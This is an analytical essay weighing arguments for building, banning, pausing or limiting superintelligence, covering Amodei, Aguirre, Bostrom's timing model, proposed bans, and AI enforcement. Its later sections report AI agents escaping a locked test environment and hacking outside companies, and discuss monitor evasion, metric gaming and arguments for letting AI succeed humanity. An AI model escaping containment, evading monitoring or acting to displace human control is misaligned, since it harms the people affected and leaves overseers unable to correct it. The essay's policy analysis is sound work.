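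Superintelligence might speed up medical progress less than Amodei's prediction suggests. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulators in the United States or Europe, which alone would take up most of the five to ten years in his prediction. He wants regulators to let AI replace some of the slow experiments, for example by predicting whether a drug is toxic, but this is the sort of narrow task that Aguirre has in mind. Some diseases persist for reasons other than a lack of intelligence. Tuberculosis still kills more than a million people a year, although doctors have been able to cure it since the middle of the twentieth century.

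Claude's role in proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 is harder for Aguirre to accommodate. Claude is a general-purpose model, and it worked so independently that its human partner could not keep up. The ability to do difficult science may come with generality. Aguirre concedes that greatly increasing any one of his three properties tends to increase the others, so a company trying to build an excellent scientific tool could end up with something close to what he would ban. But Claude is not a superintelligence, so mathematicians got this benefit without one.

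Aguirre's answer to whether people could manage even Tool AI is "a clear...maybe". He wants makers of autonomous systems to give a numerical estimate of the chance of failure and justify it, ideally with a formal proof that, for example, a person can always shut the system down. When he wrote, researchers could produce such proofs only for simple properties of short programs. AI can now write proofs millions of lines long, so the proving may no longer be the hardest part, but someone would still have to define exactly what it means for people to be in control.

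The argument from benefit therefore supports building a superintelligence only for benefits that narrower AI cannot deliver, and building it soon only if people need those benefits urgently. The argument is no help in deciding who should build it, since a cure for Alzheimer's disease, for example, would be equally welcome from Beijing or San Francisco.

### Rivals who would go on

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held back, others would build the technology nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies did, authoritarian countries would carry on. He could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop. In June he explained that this worried him because a country with powerful AI, facing one three years behind, might be like an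 army of Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen.

This argument combines a prediction that rivals would keep building with a moral claim that this would make it right to build. The prediction has some support. Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'* reports that when several heads of AI companies called for slower development in September, President Trump refused because "whoever wins AI wins". In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We must stay ahead" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

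China's leader, Xi Jinping, sounds more cautious. According to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*, he told Trump at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that he had also called for laws, monitoring and early-warning systems. But he did not offer to stop in any of these statements, and a country that is behind has its own reasons to want the country ahead to slow down.

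Rivals have sometimes shown restraint, even with weapons. In the mid-1980s the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads between them. They, and later Russia, have since got rid of most of them. In 1987 the two governments agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors check. Aguirre credits the discovery of nuclear winter, which meant that a nuclear attack would ruin the attacker even if nobody retaliated. Once both sides saw that neither could win the arms race, they had a reason to end it. He thinks a race to superintelligence is equally unwinnable.

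Biological weapons are a less encouraging case. The United States gave them up in 1969 without waiting for other countries, and in 1972 governments agreed on a treaty banning them. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly expanded its program, which was easier because the treaty did not provide for inspections. Amodei's fear would have been justified in this case, although the United States does not seem to have lost much by keeping its word.

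The atomic bomb shows that builders can also be wrong about their rivals. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared Germany would get the bomb first. By late 1944 there was good evidence that Germany was far from having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly all the others stayed.

These cases suggest that restraint is possible when both sides see more danger than advantage in continuing and can check on each other. Amodei wrote in January that there was no meaningful way to enforce a halt. Yet in the same essay he proposed to hold authoritarian countries back for a few years by denying them advanced chips and the equipment to make them. If chips are scarce enough for that to work, inspectors could also use them to find out who is training what, which is the basis of Aguirre's plan. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that AI has such a bottleneck. If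 they are right, both export controls and inspections would be much weaker.

Trump and Xi may have made a small start. Bessent announced in November that they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi proposed working together to keep AI under human control. If both governments keep to the agreement, it will limit how armies use AI but not how capable AI becomes. Bessent said that it had nothing to do with the competition.

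Amodei's position has also shifted. By September he was arguing that companies must slow down and that democratic governments should try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, though in November he still called stopping "both infeasible and undesirable".

Even if Amodei is right that rivals would go on whatever anyone else did, it doesn't follow that a careful company is justified in joining them. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who needs work and objects to chemical and biological weapons. An older colleague offers him a job helping to develop them and points out that, if he refuses, a keener chemist will take it. Many people think George is still entitled to refuse, because his own actions are up to him in a way that the other chemist's are not. George would at least slow the work down by taking the job, whereas a new AI company adds another competitor, and Amodei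 concedes that being in the lead "also accelerates the field".

Suppose, for example, that a careless lab working alone has a 20% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. A careful lab with a 15% risk then enters the race, and the competition raises the careless lab's risk to 25%. If each is equally likely to finish first, and only the first machine matters, the overall risk is still 20%. The careful lab lowers the risk only if it is much safer than its rival, is more likely to win, or can compete without making anyone hurry.

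Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. So even for him, competition from rivals is not a sufficient reason to build. He also has to assume that Anthropic can build it safely, an assumption disputed by people who fear a machine that humans can't understand.

Finishing first might not settle much. Aguirre argues that the winner would have to stop everyone else from building the same thing, and that nuclear-armed governments that saw this coming would try to steal the machine or destroy it. He sees only three other ways for the race to end. The competitors could agree to stop, or somebody could make them. They could fight until none could continue. Or several could build superintelligences at about the same time, with less control over them because they had rushed.

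Anthropic maintains that democracies must lead in AI and already have a substantial advantage in computing power. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a reply to Amodei, objects that a government can be autocratic at home without threatening other countries. This is a fair point, but a government that has never attacked anyone might behave differently once nobody could resist it, and so might an elected one. If the democracies' lead is as large as Anthropic thinks, they can also give up some of it to proceed more cautiously, as Amodei recommends.

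Rivalry gives a builder, at most, a reason to build because a competitor will, and to move just fast enough to stay ahead. If all the rivals stopped, the argument would give nobody a reason to build. Any rival can also make the argument with equal sincerity, whether a Chinese engineer who distrusts the US government or an American who distrusts China's.

### Whether anyone can stop it

The computer scientist Richard Sutton helped develop reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that humanity will inevitably give way to AI or to AI-enhanced people. His argument has four steps: no government or organization speaks for humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

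The last step is more plausible if a superintelligence would be as far ahead of humans as humans are of chimpanzees, which it might be. Among people, intelligence doesn't reliably bring power, since the cleverest physicists don't run countries. The first step is too weak to support Sutton's conclusion. Stopping would take an agreement among the countries able to build the machine, and they could reach one without a world government.

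Others have made the claim more broadly. Amodei wrote in January that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment people invented the transistor, or perhaps even learned to control fire. De Garis has his Cosmists argue that people are curious by nature, so artilects are inevitable "because we will choose to do it". But people can choose differently, and sometimes do after hearing the objections. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, de Garis himself called the artilect's rise probably inevitable, though he also wanted people to be able to stop it.

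A prediction that somebody will eventually build a superintelligence is hard to test because it has no date. If a treaty held for 50 years, a believer could reply that the machine was merely late. If the prediction were that somebody will build one by 2040, it would fail if nobody had done so by then. Evidence against it could also appear earlier. Research might stall for years despite heavy spending, a leading lab might give up its lead without anyone taking its place, or inspectors might catch a government cheating on a treaty and make it stop.

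The history of human cloning counts against de Garis's idea that curiosity alone makes a thing inevitable. After scientists in Scotland announced Dolly the sheep in 1997, many people assumed that somebody would soon clone a person. As far as anyone knows, nobody has, although researchers in China announced cloned monkeys in 2018. But cloned people would have little commercial or military value, so their absence doesn't show that governments could resist building superintelligence.

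Even if superintelligence is certain to be built, that is not a reason to build it. Death is certain too, but doctors don't treat that as a reason to hasten it. If superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does, no one needs to help build it, and people would do better to work on making it safer or delaying it. Anyone who argues that they should build it because it is coming must also claim that it would be good, or that it would be better in their hands, which are the arguments from benefit and rivalry again.

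### Giving way to greater minds

Some people would welcome superintelligence even if it took humanity's place. De Garis lists six arguments his Cosmists could give for building it, but three of them (curiosity, commercial momentum and military momentum) are predictions that nobody will stop. The other three are about value. The first is that human lives last about 80 years in a universe that is billions of years old, and artilects could explore and understand it in ways people never will. The second is that building them would give scientists who have no religion something to revere. The third is that humanity's destiny is to make the next, higher form of being.

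The roboticist Hans Moravec put the idea more gently in *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). He thought of intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, and expected people to help them along and then retire in comfort. Sutton, in *The future of AI*, wants people to embrace AI as the universe's next big step, with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He told Patel that the universe had gone from dust to stars to planets to life, and was now producing designed things. The podcaster Daniel Faggella, who interviewed Sutton for *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, asks AI researchers how people should define and create a "worthy successor".

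One serious argument for building superintelligent machines is that their lives might have great value. Most people would agree that pain matters as much in a visitor from another planet as in a human being, so species can't be what makes a life valuable. If experience, understanding or love makes it valuable, a machine might one day have more of these than any person. Forethought, a research group, has published a defense of AIs that pursue the good even where the results would seem alien. It argues that human values will change a lot over time anyway, so an unfamiliar future is not a drawback unique to AI.

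Patel accepted Sutton's four steps but did not share his optimism. He pointed out that a future generation of Nazis would be human, yet nobody would be proud to hand power to them. By this argument, a successor must be good as well as descended from humanity, and somebody must be able to tell whether it is good.

De Garis wrote that one artilect, his term for a superintelligent machine, would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion human beings. In his 2008 paper, he uses the same figure for how many times faster than a brain an asteroid-sized artilect could process information. But people don't judge worth by processing speed. They don't value a pocket calculator above its owner because it does arithmetic faster, and hospitals don't treat the quickest thinkers first.

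A person can value a mind without understanding it. Few people know what it is like to be an octopus, but octopuses tend their wounds and avoid places where they have been in pain, so there is some reason to think that their lives can go well or badly for them. Machines are harder to judge because they have learned to talk about feelings from what people have written. Aguirre points out that there is no adequate theory of which physical systems can suffer, and that an AI's own reports are probably unreliable. A vast mind that nobody understood might feel joy or misery, or have no experiences at all. People could reasonably say that such a mind might be valuable, but not that the universe would gain by exchanging eight billion known lives for it.

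Sutton thinks people will understand the minds they design, whereas they have children without knowing how intelligence works. But neural networks are opaque even to the people who build them, so by that standard today's AI is more like a child than a designed mind. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton also objects to keeping powerful AI subordinate, arguing that it would be unethical to treat such systems as slaves. If he is right, their makers would have to choose between wronging them and giving up control of them. They could avoid that choice by not building them.

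Only the arguments from benefit and from succession could support building a superintelligence at all. The argument from succession is a poor one for building it soon, because Bostrom's case for putting safety before speed also applies to a future full of machines. A reader of *Alignment and succession*, an essay on LessWrong, thinks it is too early to rule out every form of succession, but wants people to think very carefully before making irreversible changes. In another episode of Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests that the worthy successor could be a wiser civilization, with AI as a set of tools for thinking more clearly. People could start working toward that with the AI they already have.

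Even if someone proved that a machine would be worth more than humanity, its admirers would need a further argument to justify staking other people's lives on it. Parents may give up their own lives for their child, but not their neighbors' lives, and a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to save five others with the organs. A strict utilitarian might accept the surgeon's trade, but most people don't, and de Garis admitted that his own ranking was monstrous "in human terms". Forethought suggests a compromise in which present human values govern this part of space and machines pursue the greatest value in distant parts, though people would have to rely on the machines to keep to it.

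Sutton replied to Patel that most people have little influence over the future anyway, since they control neither the atom bombs nor their own governments. Even if that is true, it doesn't mean they have agreed to have no influence. Later in the conversation, he said he wanted any change to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", a condition that would require builders to ask people first.

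## Refusing, postponing or slowing

People who reject the case for building a superintelligence now disagree about what to do instead. Some want a permanent ban, some want a ban until the builders meet certain conditions, some would carry on building more slowly, and some would build only up to a certain level of intelligence. These positions can lead to different decisions. If researchers in 2050 could prove that a certain superintelligence would stay under human control, and most people wanted it, supporters of a permanent ban would still forbid it, while supporters of a conditional ban would allow it. People who only wanted to slow down would probably have built one years earlier. Those who favor a limit would first ask how much smarter than people it was.

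### A permanent ban

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled a bill on September 23, 2026 that would forbid anyone to develop or deploy a superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines a superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" people's mental abilities in many areas, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

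The word "match" makes the bill's definition much broader than Bostrom's, which requires a machine to be far better than the best humans at nearly everything. Current models might already qualify, since they translate, write software and explain legal documents at least as well as most people. A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which on a strict reading could include products that millions of people use. The sponsors evidently don't want that. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

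In the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, the Associated Press, which received the bill before its release, says the definition covers a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". That is a higher bar, but according to Roll Call, the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans. Any model that can write a detective story can write a convincing lie, so somebody would have to decide how much ability to deceive should make a system illegal.

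People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means revoking a company's right to exist. The bill would permanently ban one kind of machine and pause development of other advanced AI until the new agency had written safety rules. It had no bill number when its sponsors unveiled it, and the Associated Press thought it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

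In his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Senator Bernie Sanders says the heads of the AI companies admit that they do not fully understand the technology and that it is escaping their control. This is a good reason to stop now, but it does not justify keeping a ban once people understand the technology and can control it. He says he wants to ban systems "that humanity cannot fully control", yet the bill would also ban a superintelligence that humanity could control.

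A better reason to make the ban permanent is that companies would be tempted to declare that they had met any condition for lifting it. The sponsors point out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and complain that none has taken meaningful steps to back up that promise. OpenAI has since reported that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. A later Congress could repeal even a permanent ban, but people who wanted to build the banned systems would have to win that vote first.

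### A ban with conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, is the best-known call for a conditional prohibition. It proposes a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this "will be done safely and controllably" and the plan also has "strong public buy-in". It has more than 71,000 signatures. The accompanying text describes superintelligence as able to "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", so the ban would not cover today's models.

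Both conditions have to hold, so the ban would stay if scientists agreed that a machine was safe but the public refused it, or if the public wanted it but scientists were worried. Measuring public buy-in is a separate problem. The scientific condition concerns what "will be done" and not only what could be done, so a safe design would not satisfy it if scientists expected a careless company to build the machine. Scientists would also have to agree about something that nobody has built, and the safety researchers in the TASTE study could not agree on which of two ordinary research proposals was better.

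A pause of fixed length avoids this problem. In 2023 an earlier open letter asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. But a fixed pause ends on schedule even if nobody has used the time well, while a conditional ban might never end. *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a separate bill from Sanders, draws on both ideas, quoting the 2023 letter and the Statement with its two conditions.

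Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider doom almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence today. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they propose a treaty with no end date that would ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms worldwide. But Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they seem to want somebody to build a superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long delay. They suggest first creating a team of genetically engineered supergeniuses to guide the world through the transition.

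Bostrom worries that a temporary ban could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. He compares this to a swimmer who resolves to go in but balks at the cold water. Each time the ban was due to end, the people in charge might think "not today". This would be more likely if they were always fairly young and healthy, since they would have the least to gain from hurrying.

### Building slowly

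Pacing means deliberately slowing AI development without stopping it. On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier labs published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signers a few days later, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their reason was that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research (letter text in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

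The signers asked for the means to slow AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow it now. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as a way to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary". A person could sign the letter while believing that development should continue at full speed for now.

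Amodei's two essays go further. In September he proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI development together, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. In November he set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Recursive self-improvement is the loop Good described, in which machines design better machines. For the speed limit, Amodei suggests that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a lab would otherwise produce a new generation every six months, a 75-day wait each time would stretch four generations from two years to nearly three.

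Pacing would give researchers useful extra months, but they would still be working toward the same machine. "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'", Altman wrote in September, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He wants labs to write a "safety case", an argued explanation of why a system is safe, before major training runs as well as before release. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, objects that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence, which makes others race too, and that even the best safety practices it hopes to spread are "woefully inadequate".

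In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws call on the labs to agree immediately on a framework for pacing AI development. They want the labs to keep working together until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability. The proposal would be much closer to a conditional ban if it required the labs to wait for that progress before going further.

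### Building up to a limit

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how smart a superintelligence may become relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows and as people become more capable. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

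Altman and Brockman argue that humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. This accepts much of the argument from incomprehensibility, because it treats a large gap between the system and human understanding as a danger in itself. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that they asked other labs to make the same commitment.

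They favor setting the thresholds with a measure called perplexity, alongside other tests. A language model reads a text and gives a probability to each word or piece of a word that might come next. If it always gave the right one a probability of one in two, its perplexity would be 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. At one in four it would be 4, so lower is better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki reports that the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity has fallen from about 2.7 to less than about 2.2.

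These small changes have come with large new abilities. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that a model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing mathematical questions one after another. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. He wants the labs to agree not to cross a set limit until their monitoring reaches a definite milestone, such as a successor to reading models' written reasoning.

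Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on December 4 that the measure would restrict the wrong models. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on his reply, gives figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score comes from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many tests.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
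| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A perplexity limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3, because perplexity measures what a model learns from predicting text. Labs then use reinforcement learning to train the model to write code and solve problems, which can greatly improve its abilities without changing its perplexity. Kaplan also warned that labs could game the measure, and that limiting training on text prediction would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to pursue high scores. He would combine tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, outside auditors inside the labs, and a delay before a new model helps to develop its successor.

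Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against using perplexity alone, though Altman and Brockman did not propose that. Pachocki concedes that labs' numbers are hard to compare and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's numbers because they come from the company's own code.

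Neither company has a measure of how far a machine exceeds human understanding. Even quite small language models predict text better than people do, so perplexity has no obvious human level to measure from. Altman leaves it to society to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. Until somebody decides, the proposal could turn into any of the others. It would be a form of pacing if the limit rose every few months, and close to a permanent ban if the limit never rose beyond what people can understand.

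### When waiting pays

Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, aging and other causes, or about 62 million a year, roughly 0.75% of the people now alive. Suppose that a successful superintelligence would end all deaths and a failed one would kill everybody. Then, counting only people alive today, a year's delay would be expected to save as many lives as it lost if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 0.75 percentage points.

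The exact figure is lower, because people killed by an early launch would not benefit from it. If the risk after waiting is 10%, the break-even drop is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68 points. If the risk is still 50%, the break-even drop is 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.38 points.

By this reckoning, a large improvement in safety may not justify a long wait. In the earlier example, the risk is 10% now and 6% after ten years of research. Launching now means 820 million expected deaths. During a ten-year wait, about 620 million people would die of ordinary causes, and a 6% risk to the other 7.58 billion would add 455 million expected deaths, for a total of nearly 1.08 billion. For the wait to break even, the research would have to reduce the risk to about 2.6%. But if researchers could get it to 6% in two years, the total would be about 610 million, and waiting would be better.

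Assuming that a superintelligence would prevent all ordinary deaths gives the highest estimate of how many would result from delay. If it prevented only half of them, a year's delay would lead to half as many deaths. Deaths that doctors would learn to prevent anyway, with narrower AI or none, shouldn't be counted either. But a superintelligence might also protect people against engineered pandemics or nuclear war. If it would remove a 0.25% yearly chance that one of these kills everybody, the expected deaths from a year's delay, including ordinary ones, would be about 1% of the people now alive.

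Counting future generations changes the result far more. If people would otherwise keep having children for another million years, extinction would prevent about 130 trillion births. The 62 million deaths during a year of delay are about one two-millionth of that, so the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by one in two million. Bostrom put safety far ahead of speed in 2003, when he counted future people, but most of the best delays he calculated in 2026, counting only existing people, were a few years or less.

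Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects Hunt and Yampolskiy's comparison with Russian roulette. He assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and another 1,400 if it succeeds and keeps everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Launching it then gives people more years on average if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the risk that it kills everyone, so x must be below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the limit drops to 33%.

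Those figures compare launching now with never launching. To find the best time to launch, Bostrom lets the risk fall by a fixed fraction each year. His formula implies that people should wait until the risk has dropped to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r measures how fast safety improves. He sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5%, and m₁ at 1/1,400, or about 0.07%. If the risk falls by a tenth of its current value each year, r is about 0.105 and the acceptable risk is about 19%. If it halves each year, r is about 0.69 and the acceptable risk is about 3%, because a short wait then buys so much safety.

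Bostrom's results depend heavily on an annual death rate of 2.5%, which follows from an average remaining lifespan of 40 years. But deaths are not spread evenly over those years, since most people alive today are young or middle-aged. In his model, about 22% of people alive today would die within ten years, compared with about 8% at the present rate of 0.75% a year. Using 0.75% in the same formula makes the best waits longer.

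| Risk if launched now | Yearly fall in that risk | Best wait at 2.5% deaths a year | Best wait at 0.75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | A tenth | None | 4.8 years |
| 20% | A tenth | 8 months | 11.4 years |
| 50% | A tenth | 9.4 years | 20.1 years |
| 10% | Half | 1.6 years | 3.4 years |
| 50% | Half | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |

The longest waits in the last column are somewhat overestimated, because the death rate of people alive today would rise as they aged. Still, for the risks that many researchers accept, the choice between launching at once and waiting about five years can depend on this one number.

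Other assumptions change the answer less. Many people care less about benefits in the distant future than about staying alive now. If they discount each later year by 3%, the eight-month wait becomes about two and a half years. Few people would stake their lives on a coin toss that might double their remaining years, and allowing for this caution also lengthens the wait. But the wait gets shorter if life after success would be much better as well as longer. A medical breakthrough could matter more than any of these. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that aging would soon slow by 90%, it might make sense to launch 50 years later, since most of them would live to see the launch. This strengthens Aguirre's case for using narrower AI on medicine first.

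Nobody knows how fast the risk would fall. Bostrom expects it to fall fastest once researchers can study a system capable of superintelligence that they have not fully deployed. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This works only if researchers can contain the system safely while they study it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, which were not superintelligent, escaped a locked testing environment in July and hacked into at least two outside companies.

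The surgery comparison also leaves out that everyone would have the operation together, whether or not they agreed to it. A healthy 22-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying in the next year, and an 85-year-old has roughly a 10% chance. If each considered only their own survival, the 22-year-old would wait a year to reduce the risk from launching by a tenth of a percentage point, while the 85-year-old would want a reduction of nearly ten points. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and thinks that giving priority to the worst off would favor an earlier launch, since old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from it. But people may not vote according to their own odds of survival. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom writes at 58 that he fears AI will kill him before he is 65, and calls Bostrom's case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances.

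### Enforcement and the powers it needs

In 2023 *Governance of superintelligence*, by OpenAI's leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, argued that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. Two of the three now propose limits that somebody would also have to enforce. InfoCom notes that they leave open how to enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

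The surveillance a ban would need depends on what it forbids. If superintelligence required enormous data centers, inspectors could concentrate on a few sites. But Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold California uses to define a frontier model, and many took far fewer. Ten thousand chips of the kind labs commonly bought in 2023 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about ten months, if each managed 4 × 10¹⁴ a second. They would use about as much electricity as 10,000 American homes, no more than many factories use. Inspectors would probably have to track the chips, starting from the factories that make them.

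Yudkowsky and Soares also want to ban research into better algorithms, because these let builders get the same result with fewer chips. That would mean policing what scientists study and publish, which is a much greater power than inspecting buildings. Bostrom warns that the means of enforcing a pause could make the future more totalitarian. He also imagines a ban lasting until consumer computers can run a superintelligence, at which point nobody could enforce it.

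This objection is strongest against a permanent ban. As chips and algorithms improve, enforcers would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers, and eventually perhaps everyone's. A ten-year ban could rely mainly on monitoring large data centers and a few chip factories. International inspectors have checked civil nuclear plants for decades without turning the countries they visit into police states. Unrestricted development can also concentrate power. Altman wrote in September that the results could be "extremely dystopian" if one person or company used an extraordinarily powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else.

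A government might also exempt itself. Bostrom points out that a pause with an exception for national security would move the work from companies into the military, which would be less open and perhaps less skilled at alignment. Sanders and Casar would bind every "person or entity", but they do not mention the armed forces in their summary. A conditional ban would also require regulators to define what counts as safe enough. Bostrom thinks such a ban could in theory be better than an outright one but would be hard to write precisely. The trouble over "match or exceed" suggests that even an outright ban needs careful wording.

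### Secret and foreign development

The ban Sanders and Casar propose would take effect in the United States without waiting for other countries. The government would then pursue international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Sanders answers that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and that Trump could do the same with Xi.

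Bostrom fears that a loosely enforced treaty would leave development to the least cooperative countries and to secret programs in countries that had signed. This is a real drawback, but a ban could still reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that open development carries a 10% risk and a secret program, working in a hurry without outside checks, would carry 30%. A ban would lower the overall risk if the chance of a secret program succeeding was less than one in three. That calculation leaves out what a government willing to cheat might do with a machine that obeyed it, which is a reason to require a much lower chance before adopting a ban.

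A pause could also lead to a sudden leap when it ends, if chips and algorithms keep improving while companies stop training models. People would then have had no practice living with the models in between. Bostrom therefore sees more promise in a leading lab using part of its lead to take extra precautions, since this needs no treaty and ends when a rival catches up. OpenAI's September pause was a step of this kind. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks, although it said that safety incidents had not prompted the decision. Bostrom estimates that the leading labs are only a few months apart, so none of them could wait long.

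For a longer delay, he suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors from each country checked that the other's biggest AI centers were idle. Both countries would still have to account for smaller centers, because a few buildings full of older chips can now train a very capable model.

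## Who decides at present, and whether anyone does

Such a pause would have to bind every company able to train a frontier model, and there are few of them. Five American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) have agreed to show new models to a federal testing center before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Meta also trains large models. Chinese companies including DeepSeek and Alibaba are not far behind.

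Many people therefore complain that a handful of people are deciding for everyone. Daily Maverick's *When did the rest of us consent to AI?* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said in February 2026 that the future of AI should not be left to "the whims of a few billionaires". Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, told the podcast The Diary Of A CEO in November 2025 that six people were choosing for eight billion others, who had never agreed to it.

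Amodei has more or less agreed. When Anderson Cooper asked him on CBS's *60 Minutes* who had elected him and Sam Altman, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). He added that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. The interview aired on November 16, 2025 (Reason, *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation*, 2025), and Fortune covered it the next day, although a Townhall commentary mistakenly dates it to November 2026.

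### Who controls the labs

Harris's figure of six fits if one counts the heads of the American companies. Most of them answer to somebody, at least on paper.

| Company | Who runs it | Who could replace that person |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | The board, most of whose members a trust elects |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | The board, whose members a nonprofit foundation appoints |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | The parent company, Alphabet, whose two founders hold about half the votes |
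| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Nobody without his consent, since he holds more than half the votes |
| xAI | Elon Musk | Probably nobody, since he has extra votes in its parent company, SpaceX |
| Microsoft | Its chief executive | The board, which ordinary shareholders elect |

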